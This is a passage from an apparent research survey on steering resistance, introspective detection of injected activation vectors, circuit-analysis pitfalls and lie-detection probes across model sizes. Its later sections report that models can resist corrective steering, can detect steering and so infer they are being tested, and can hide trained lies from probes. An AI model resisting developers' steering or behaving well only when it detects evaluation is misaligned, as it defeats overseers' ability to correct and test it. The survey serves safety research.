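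These latents don't all detect off-topic text. About half were no more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones. On 20 new questions, removing only the latents that favoured on-topic text reduced ESR about as much as removing only those that favoured off-topic text. Removing all 26 latents lowered ESR on these questions from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of only three responses out of about 240 per condition.

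### Changing how often models restart

An instruction to self-correct has a much larger effect than removing latents. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and return to the task if it noticed itself drifting, the share of responses with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and ESR rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts still failed to improve the answer. The instruction had more effect in larger models, which may only mean that they follow such instructions better.

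Training had a similar effect. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on invented answers containing an off-topic passage, an admission of the mistake and a new attempt. With more such examples in training, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that helped stayed flat. The model was never steered during training, so it may have learned the phrases of self-correction without the ability to stay on topic.

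Steering can change how well models recover over many tokens. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Steering that suppressed backtracking made them slightly worse at recovering from a wrong proposed answer. Steering the opposite way made them slightly better, probably because it lowered their confidence in the wrong answer.

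### What the comparison says about size

The ESR results are weak evidence that resistance grows with size, because the five models differ in more than size. Within Gemma 2, the 27-billion-parameter model still stayed below 1%. Testing Llama 3.1 70B would have helped, because it has the same number of parameters as Llama 3.3 70B but different post-training.

The steering layer also differed between models. McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B at layer 33 of 80, where the results were clearer than at layer 50, which its SAE was trained on. For the 27B Gemma model, they tried two layers and kept the one with more ESR. Llama 3.3 70B had 47 layers after the steered one, compared with 13 in Llama 3.1 8B. Hodgeson (2026) calls the size trend preliminary in *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, an article from AE Studio, the company where most of the researchers work.

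The 3.8% rate of visible recovery is a share of all steered responses, including some that had nothing to recover from. First attempts tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed. If every first attempt had scored either 0 or 90, an average of 26 would mean that about 29% were fine from the start. The recovery rate among the derailed ones would then be about 5.4%, which is still low.

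None of these figures include silent recovery, where the model gradually corrects its answer without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for gradual shifts, but it was unreliable. On the responses it rated highest, its scores averaged 8.2 out of 10, while a human's averaged 3.3. Both the smaller models and Llama 3.3 70B might therefore recover more often than the figures show.

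### Detecting a change to the activations

A model that could detect the vector directly wouldn't have to wait for its text to go wrong. To test for this ability, Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. A response counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the injected concept, so that it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

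Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The models usually didn't report weak vectors, while strong ones took over the answer or garbled it. When Lindsey left out the explanation in the prompt and only asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its answers in 2 of 50 injected trials suggested that it had detected the vector.

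The two Opus models were the most capable tested, but detection among the other Claude models did not closely follow capability. Post-training seems to matter more. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, before post-training, claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42% of trials without. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose training stages are all public, the ability to detect injections appeared only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The detection rate was 11.5 percentage points below the false-alarm rate before that stage and 9.8 points above it afterwards, although the model's size had not changed.

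The same paper found a higher detection rate in Qwen3-235B than in the post-trained Gemma 3 27B. It traced Gemma's reports to features just after the injection layer that respond to many kinds of disturbance. These features suppress later ones that otherwise produce the default answer, "no".

Models may also have more information about an injection than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found signs of detection in the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but these signs faded in the last layers. The model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that adding one trained vector to Gemma raised detection of new concepts by 75 points without increasing false alarms. A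 low detection rate under one prompt can therefore understate how well a model can detect injections.

### What a "yes" means

Several later studies question whether such reports show that a model is monitoring itself. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reproduced the basic effect in large Qwen and Llama models, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials. But the models often reported an injection and then named the wrong concept, frequently "apple".

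*Introspection or entropy?* offers a simpler explanation, based on 14 open models. Injecting a vector tends to shrink the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no", whatever the question. As an invented example, suppose it shrinks every gap by 60%. If "no" leads by 4 logits when a researcher asks about injected thoughts, the lead falls to 1.6 and the chance of "yes" rises from 2% to 17%. If "no" leads by 10 when the researcher asks whether the Earth is flat, the lead falls to 4 and the chance of "yes" rises only to 2%. Lindsey had checked that injections didn't produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions, but a test that counts answers could miss this effect.

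The detection question's average advantage over the factual ones was close to zero logits. The advantage varied widely between models, with no relation to size, from +4.14 in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 in one with 32 billion. The models were no more likely to say "yes" when the question named the injected concept than when it named an unrelated one.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition in which the model was prompted to be obsessed with a concept but its activations weren't changed. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injection in this condition too. Even when given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, they couldn't reliably distinguish it from an injection. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported anything, so a large model doesn't necessarily show the effect.

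In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated many of these experiments on a wide range of models, called the results "fairly messy", and concluded that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. The models most likely to have the real ability are closed, so outsiders can't test them this way.

The dispute over introspection matters little for control, because a model that only registers that something is unusual could still behave differently when someone steers it. It would be more reassuring if shrinking logit gaps explained the "yes", since the answer would then be just another side effect of the vector and would give the model nothing to act on.

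### Detection without resistance

Developers can train models to detect steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report and name injected concepts, then tested them on 121 concepts they hadn't seen in training. None of the models reported an injected concept when there wasn't one. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also steered five of the models towards chosen wrong answers to 150 factual questions and measured how often the models gave those answers, averaged over six steering strengths.

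| Model | Detection before training | Detection after | Steered to wrong answer before training | Steered to wrong answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
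| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |

All five models became easier to steer after learning to detect steering. This is partly because strong vectors often made the original models incoherent, which counts as a failure to steer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also think the signal behind a model's report of steering doesn't feed back into the rest of the computation, so nothing cancels the vector.

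In the two families with a small and a large model, the large one detected more. But the 9-billion-parameter Gemma did better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and in a separate test of injection depth, Llama 3 8B reached 88% at about the same layer as in the main experiment. The 43.3% may therefore reflect that training run more than model size. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found a more regular trend in Gemma 4. On a test that involved comparing injection strengths, accuracy was about 85% in the smallest model, 90% in the next and 95% in the largest, which has 26 billion parameters.

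Trained detection is also narrow. Gemma 2 9B detected about 90% of vectors from methods that produce vectors much like those it was trained on, but only 1% from a method that produces quite different ones. Training reduced its score on a set of mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%, though slightly weakening the fine-tuning recovered some of the loss. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small model to detect every injection and name 84% of the concepts, but found limited transfer to other tests of self-monitoring.

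### Protection and interference

According to McKenzie and colleagues, a model that returns to its task under steering could withstand tampering with its activations. But it could also resist a developer's attempts to make it safer by steering, since it can't distinguish a helpful vector from a harmful one. Hodgeson gives examples of steering that this resistance might weaken, including shaping a model's persona during training and reducing its awareness that it is being tested.

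So far the protective effect is small. Even when instructed to stay on track, Llama 3.3 70B did not visibly recover in about 85% of its steered responses. A company couldn't rely on the instruction as a defence, though it takes almost no effort to add.

The threat to corrective steering is harder to judge, because the experiments used vectors that made answers obviously irrelevant. Steering a model to be more honest or less flattering changes how it answers, usually without changing the subject. If restarts are mainly a response to off-topic text, such steering should trigger fewer of them. But a model trained to behave a certain way might also correct departures from that behaviour. McKenzie and colleagues list safety-relevant steering as an open question, and Hodgeson says a grant from the UK AI Security Institute will fund work on it.

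Detection could cause trouble in safety tests even if the model doesn't resist steering. Evaluators sometimes steer a model to make it behave as if it weren't being tested. If the model can detect the vector, it could infer that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that evaluators shouldn't treat steering as invisible. Lindsey's result of 2 in 50 suggests that unprompted detection was rare in the leading Claude models of 2025, but companies would have to repeat the test on each new model.

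## What compensation does to causal claims about circuits

Researchers often infer that a component produces a behaviour because removing it changes the behaviour, and they use such inferences to assemble a circuit, the small set of components they think carries out the behaviour. Compensation undermines this reasoning in two ways. Removing an important component may change nothing because another one takes over, and a circuit that can produce the behaviour by itself may be only one of many that can. Researchers have a good method for finding the backups of a component they already know about, but no comparable way to show that a circuit is the only one.

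### Two paths to the same answer

Suppose that, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit, a model answers correctly if either of two paths, A or B, works, while a third component, D, plays no part in the task. When at least one path works, the correct answer's logit is 4 higher than that of the next most likely answer.

| Removed | Lead of the right answer | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | – |
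| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 0 |
| A and D | 4 | 0 |
| B and D | 4 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 4 |

Removing one component at a time gives A, B and D the same score, so a researcher who relied on this test would dismiss all three. Tests of sufficiency have the opposite problem, because the model still gets the answer right when the researcher switches off everything except A, or everything except B. Two researchers could therefore report circuits that share no components, and both circuits would have perfect scores.

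The circuit that a method reports can depend on the order in which it tests the model's parts. A common automated method, ACDC, tests connections between components one at a time and deletes those that seem not to matter. If either of two connections is enough on its own, ACDC deletes the one it tests first and keeps the other. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, varied only the order in which ACDC tested the attention heads within each layer of GPT-2. The resulting circuits averaged 353 connections. Of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them.

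### Finding the backups of a known component

Testing every pair of components would expose the overlap between A and B, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, while Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 heads, which form about 13 million. Testing pairs may not be enough. GPT-2 small has three name movers, so a test that removes all three plus one possible backup involves four heads, and there are over 17 million ways to choose four heads from 144.

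*Conditional Co-Ablation*, from July 2026, avoids most of this work by starting from a set S of components that the researcher already knows to be important. The procedure is:

1. Run the intact model and the model without S, and record both outputs.
2. Remove each remaining component u from the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
3. Remove u from the model that already lacks S, and measure the change again.
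4. Rank the components by how much their effect has grown:

score(u) = E(removing u after S) − E(removing u alone)

Here E is the size of the change in the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability. In the two-path example, if S contains only A, removing B has no effect while A is present but a large effect once A is gone, so B gets a high score. D scores zero, as does any component whose removal has the same effect in both conditions, which keeps generally important components from ranking above the backups.

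The method needs two shared runs plus two for each candidate, so the number of runs rises in proportion to the number of components. With the three name movers as S, it takes 284 runs per prompt in GPT-2 small and would take about 10,000 in Llama 3.1 70B.

The main test was whether the method could find the eight known backup name movers among the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small. The researchers scored each ranking by its AUC, the chance that a true backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for guessing. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone gave 0.60, the best other method that uses only the intact model gave 0.67, and conditional co-ablation gave 0.94. Conditional co-ablation still ranked some wrong heads near the top, and its average precision, which penalises such errors more heavily, was 0.56 out of 1.

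The high AUC depended on removing the right heads first. When the researchers instead removed other trios of heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40. When they held the normalisation factors fixed, it rose to 0.98, so rescaling doesn't explain why the backups stand out.

Results outside this circuit are weaker. The rank correlation between the growth in a head's effect and the repair it provided averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads the method selected completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they outperformed the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

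The method also needs a known component to start from. In the two-path example, single removals would never identify A, so the researcher wouldn't know to put it in S. The name movers were easier to find because they write the answer directly to the output, but a head that passes information to later heads doesn't have this direct effect. Restoring one component at a time in a corrupted run can identify a component like A, and the researcher can then use co-ablation to look for its backups.

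### Counting every explanation

In a very small network, researchers can list every possible circuit and count how many work. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for a network trained on XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and 85 of its subnetworks computed XOR perfectly.

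Each of these circuits could also be explained in many ways. For example, XOR can be described as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". When Méloux and colleagues matched neurons to logical steps like these, they found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. When the researchers instead started from a known algorithm and looked for places where the network might carry it out, the median rose from 8 to 3,700. Most of the circuit counts are too low, because the researchers tested only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network.

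The task stayed the same while the network grew, which weakens the evidence that larger models are harder to explain. In a second experiment, Méloux and colleagues fixed the width at three neurons and trained the network on more logical functions at once. The number of explanations fell as they went from one function to four, then levelled off. So the number of explanations depends on spare capacity, much as overlap in the argument from biology depends on the number of parts per function. Larger language models also learn to do more, and these experiments can't show whether their spare capacity grows.

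Another weakness of matching a network to an algorithm is that the researcher needs a map from activations to the algorithm's variables, and a flexible enough map can make almost any algorithm fit. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. They also matched untrained, randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for the sentences about Mary and John with 100% accuracy. Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem, but the analysis then depends on the model storing its variables linearly, and models don't store every concept that way.

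### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

A language model has too many subnetworks to list, so Chen and colleagues searched for alternative circuits. They trained an on-off switch for every connection in GPT-2 to find a sparse circuit that could do a task with all other connections set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections.

On the sentences about Mary and John, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the model's total. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. They shared 96 connections, while two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The results were similar on eight other tasks. Chen and colleagues found 20 circuits for the sentences about names, and only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

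They take this as evidence that the model has several working mechanisms at once, not just backups that become active after damage. Their own results give a reason to doubt this. Removing the first circuit from the full model cut accuracy to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. The second circuit works when everything else is off, so the drop could come from losing the connections the two circuits share, or from interference by the rest of the model. Either way, the two circuits aren't interchangeable the way A and B are.

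A circuit that works in isolation may use a route that the intact model doesn't. The smallest circuit that Chen and colleagues found has three connections, running from the input to the first MLP layer, to one attention head, and to the output. It chose the right name 86.7% of the time. The head seems to be the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied, which lowers the right name's logit in the intact model. With most of its inputs cut, the head can't select where to attend. If it attends about equally to every word and suppresses each one, John's logit falls more than Mary's because John appears twice. This is only a possible explanation, but if it is right, the circuit works by counting names and doesn't show how GPT-2 normally solves the task.

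Removing any one of these connections from the full model leaves accuracy above 99%, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. This resembles the two-path example, except that the three connections form a single chain, so cutting one should already stop whatever travels along it. The connections clearly depend on one another, but the result doesn't show what makes up for the loss of one.

Chen and colleagues also argue that alternatives should multiply as models get larger. Suppose a prediction depends on the summed contributions of many connections. Twenty connections have about a million possible subsets, and 40 have about a trillion. With more subsets, more of them will add up to nearly the same total, and any total that keeps the right answer ahead preserves the prediction. The arithmetic is correct, but the count covers subsets that a researcher could select. It doesn't show that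 a larger model contains more mechanisms that would take over if another were lost.

### What the removal of a group shows

Compensation can hide a component's importance, but a large effect from removing components can also mislead. In one demonstration in Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing a group of 18 neurons changes the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons doesn't. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used smaller models to examine how much such a result reveals. Each group had 12 neurons, few enough to test all 4,096 subsets.

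In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two possible capitals for a country. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero did almost nothing. Giving the selected neurons their values from questions about other countries also did almost nothing. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so setting them to zero removed something the model needs for the task in general rather than information about a particular country. Without the test using other countries' values, the 27% drop would normally count as good evidence that these neurons help the model recall capitals.

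The second experiment used two-step questions like the riddle, where the model must first identify Simba and then the killer of Simba's father. Yavuz set the 12 neurons to the values they had when the model answered only the first step.

| Model | Questions where the group changed the preferred answer | Of these, questions where two non-overlapping subsets each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
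| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

Random groups never changed the answer. The selected neurons worked on rephrased versions of the same question but had little effect on other questions, so they were more specific than those in the first experiment. But the full group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* riddle, the smallest subset that worked had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

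Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the right answer had a small lead. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a lead below 4 logits, and for 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data. The same pattern could also arise without any backups if the neurons' effects simply add up. Suppose each of 12 neurons can lower the lead by 0.5. Overturning a lead of 2 takes five neurons, and the group contains two separate sets of five, but overturning a lead of 4 takes nine, and any two sets of nine must overlap. In the experiments, adding up the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of subsets fairly well.

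The choice of unit also matters. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest importance scores. The task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of the examples. They then compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the average damage from removing the circuits of the other five tasks.

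| Unit | Units per model | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 234–1,188 | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 229,376–350,208 | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and layers were consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task. Removing the addition circuit hurt addition, but removing another task's circuit did about as much damage on average. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 were whole MLP layers. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but they varied so much between examples that they hardly described the task as a whole. SAE latents gave results similar to those for neurons in the one model where they were tested.

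The circuits also depended heavily on how importance was measured. Two standard methods applied to the same task produced circuits that had less in common than the circuits a single method produced for two different tasks. A study that used one method on a small model and another on a large model could easily mistake the difference between methods for an effect of size.

### Activations outside their natural range

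An intervention can also make a model do something that it never does on ordinary text. Suppose a pair of activations always lies on or inside a circle of radius 1, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). The result is (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre, even though each value is normal on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found such shifts in practice with three common methods, including using SAEs and patching average differences.

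Their small worked example shows how this can mislead. A network sorts activations with four entries into class A or class B, and each class has two typical members:

- class A has (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0),
- class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).

One hidden unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs zero for all four natural activations, so it plays no part in normal decisions. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first member of class B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which makes the unit output 0.5. This output alone switches the network's answer to class A. A researcher would conclude that the vector captures how the network normally distinguishes the classes, although the switch depended on a unit that is inactive for all natural activations.

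An intervention that pushes activations outside their natural range does no harm if the difference doesn't affect later layers. Whether it does harm can also depend on the claim being made. A developer who only wants the network to output class A may not care which unit produced that output. But Grant and colleagues show that an intervention that looks safe in one context can push the network towards an unrelated answer in another, and no one can test every context. They propose training the method that builds the interventions to keep activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the shift without making the interventions less accurate, though it doesn't guarantee that interventions will never activate an unusual pathway.

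### Steering without the model's own variable

Even if adding a vector makes a model translate into Spanish, the model may not use that vector to represent the task. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) first built a case where the model does use the representation being changed. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed the internal value of one written state without changing the visible text.

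The model applied the next move to the changed value in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the prediction changed to match. This is much stronger evidence than a changed answer alone, because the edited value had the right consequences in later steps.

They next tested function vectors, a kind of steering vector made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. The task was translating English words into Spanish for Llama and putting verbs into the past tense for Qwen. Each model received either correct examples or the same examples with the answers shuffled, and the vector was meant to restore the right behaviour on the shuffled prompts.

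If the vector recreates the model's own representation of the task, copying the real activation from the correct prompt should work at least as well. The table compares the interventions with a 100% baseline, which is copying the real activation at the chosen layer and every later one.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the real activation | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Vector scaled to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
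| Vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |

At its usual strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. It worked without reproducing the model's normal activation. Perhaps later layers keep drawing information from the shuffled examples earlier in the text, so a change at one position has to be much larger than the natural one to have a lasting effect.

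The two models also differed in how much the vector's direction mattered. Llama responded to the intended vector and hardly at all to others of the same length. In Qwen, some vectors made for other purposes worked slightly better than the intended one. The results show that successful steering isn't enough to identify a variable the model itself uses, but they don't show that steering vectors in general are unnatural. The study used one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, and it edited only the last token of the prompt. The model's own representation of the task could be spread over several positions or layers.

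### Why circuits can still be useful

Backups that hide a component completely, like those in the two-path example, seem to be uncommon. Most self-repair is partial, so removing a single component would usually underestimate its effect but not miss it. The larger Pythia models in Gupta and colleagues' study also repaired less than the smaller ones.

Importance also tends to be concentrated in relatively few components, as *Through the Looking Glass* found. This makes joint tests more practical, because a researcher can start with the most important ones, and the top 20 form only 190 pairs. Those 20 may leave out a dormant backup, which conditional co-ablation can find.

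Circuits that look different may also work the same way. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict D. The researchers used common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others, and ran each extraction three times.

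The models appear to use the same mechanism for common and rare tokens, even though the circuits found for each contained different connections. Connections found only with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections that appeared in most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between common and rare tokens left the computation intact. As a check, Makou and colleagues trained small models that used two separate mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference.

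This is good evidence that automated methods can exaggerate how many mechanisms a model has. It doesn't rule out small differences, or differences inside a head or at particular positions in the text. It also doesn't fully contradict the results from GPT-2, because Chen and colleagues searched for circuits with as little in common as possible, while Makou and colleagues let the differences arise from the data and repeated runs. Even in GPT-2, the 11 connections that appeared in all 20 circuits were enough for more than 90% accuracy.

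How much it matters whether a circuit is unique depends on the claim. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but make identical predictions. An engineer who needs only a reliable way to change a behaviour can use any circuit that provides one. In a safety example from Joshi, Mueller and colleagues' *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), changing some activations makes a model refuse harmful requests. This supports the claim that the intervention changes refusals under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that these activations are the model's only refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new ways of tricking the model. A developer who wants to guarantee that a dangerous behaviour is gone needs the stronger claim, because a single overlooked path could bring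 it back.

### Circuits in small and large models

If large models used the same mechanisms as small ones, researchers could study the small ones and avoid much of this difficulty. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a way to test whether two models use the same mechanism without first describing it. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then compare the models' internal representations. If two models are no easier to tell apart than variants of one model, the test treats them as working the same way.

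Sun and Toneva first tried the test on 600 small transformers built to follow six known procedures, and it separated most of them correctly. On the sentences about Mary and John, model family mattered more than size. Similarity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between them, and the Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters counted as equivalent. Sun and Toneva note that earlier work by Tigges and colleagues had also found one consistent mechanism across Pythia sizes, though the larger models needed more components to carry it out.

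Even so, models with the same mechanism can respond very differently to damage, as Gupta and colleagues' Pythia models did on the same kind of sentences. Studying a small model may therefore show how a large one solves a task, but not how the large one will respond to losing a component. The equivalence test also alters components chosen using circuits from earlier studies, so any mistakes in those circuits carry over to its results.

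*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), the best-known early attempt at circuit analysis on a much larger model, studied the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The usual tools still worked well enough to find a small set of attention heads and MLP layers behind the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but the researchers could only partly explain how the heads identified the right letter.

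Nearly all of the evidence on alternative circuits comes from models with at most 4 billion parameters, and none comes from a frontier model. Yavuz couldn't repeat the *Lion King* test on Qwen3-32B because the model didn't fit in the available memory. The computation needed to test every subset also grows quickly, since each additional neuron doubles the number of subsets. The original group of 18 neurons has 262,144 subsets, and a group of 40 would have about a trillion.

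## Whether larger models are easier to monitor

Reading a model's activations could get easier with size even if removing or steering them gets harder. A probe reads activations without changing them, so there is no change for later layers to repair or cancel. In most tests so far, probes have worked better on larger or more capable models. But nearly all of these tests use models that researchers prompted to lie or misbehave, and probes often do much worse on models trained to lie.

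### Reading and intervening

The redundancy that makes ablations misleading can help a probe. Suppose four parts of a model each carry a noisy signal of whether it is lying. Removing one part may change nothing, but a probe can average all four. If the signal is one standard deviation higher for lies than for true statements, a probe on one part has an AUC of 76%, meaning that a random lie scores higher than a random true statement 76% of the time. If the noise in the four parts is independent, averaging them halves the noise and raises the AUC to 92%. If the four parts share the same noise, averaging doesn't help.

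However, a probe may read a copy of the signal that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model stores a user's age in two places, but only one affects its answers. A probe on the other copy works as long as the two match. If further training changes only the copy in use, the probe will keep reporting the old value.

As the example with the cat and happy vectors showed, the best directions for reading and steering can differ. Still, directions found by classifying text as English or Chinese also worked for making a model translate. Beaglehole and colleagues point out that there was no obvious reason to expect this, since the two languages are easy to tell apart by their characters alone. Why detection and steering are linked in this way remains an open question.

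### Detecting false and harmful text

Beaglehole and colleagues used probes that combine results from every layer. They scored the probes by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of targets that the probe catches).

On HaluEval, a benchmark of invented facts, the best probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 of 0.94. GPT-4o scored 0.66 when prompted to judge the same text, and the 8B model scored 0.53 when asked directly. The probe's advantage shrank on less familiar material. The best probe scored 0.72 when the researchers applied directions learned from question answering to a more general hallucination test. On a third hallucination benchmark, FAVA, it was about level with GPT-4o.

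Three other benchmarks allow a comparison between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

| Benchmark | Best probe, 8B | Best probe, 70B | 8B asked directly | 70B asked directly | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm (harmful requests) | 0.815 | 0.850 | 0.575 | 0.426 | 0.127 |
| ToxicChat (toxic messages) | 0.729 | 0.754 | 0.426 | 0.588 | 0.544 |
| TruthGen (false answers) | 0.890 | 0.909 | 0.845 | 0.892 | 0.899 |

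The gains from size are small but consistent. Beaglehole and colleagues tried nine kinds of probe on each benchmark, and the larger model scored higher in 24 of the 27 comparisons. On TruthGen, only the probe built on the 70B model beat GPT-4o, though GPT-4o may have had an advantage because earlier GPT models wrote many of the answers.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of how probes compare with a current judge. These benchmarks also test whether a model's activations distinguish different kinds of text, much of it written by people or other models, which is a different problem from detecting that the model itself is lying.

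### Lies that researchers asked for

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) compares lie detection across four Llama models of different sizes. The detector's AUC rose from 98.1% at 1 billion parameters to 98.9% at 3 billion, 99.3% at 8 billion and 99.5% at 70 billion. Most of the improvement came between 1 billion and 8 billion, and all four scores are too close to the maximum to show how the models would differ on harder lies.

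*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, makes the broadest comparison, covering 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions under instructions that encouraged either honesty or lying. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it knew the truth. Half of the lying instructions also told the model to maintain the lie if challenged.

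They compared four detectors:

- a probe on the words of the answer,
- a probe on the model's yes-or-no reply to "did you lie in the last message?",
- a classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions,
- another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the answer and the written reasoning before it.

All four methods worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. Capability here means a model's score on a combined index of benchmarks, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count. The text-reading judge also improved, so part of the trend may come from capable models lying more recognisably rather than from clearer activations.

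### Lies that come from training

Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hide something. One type assumes that the user is female and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only answers whose written reasoning showed that the model knew what it was denying. The table gives median scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed, so guessing gives 0.50.

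| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because lies were included only if they were visible in the reasoning.

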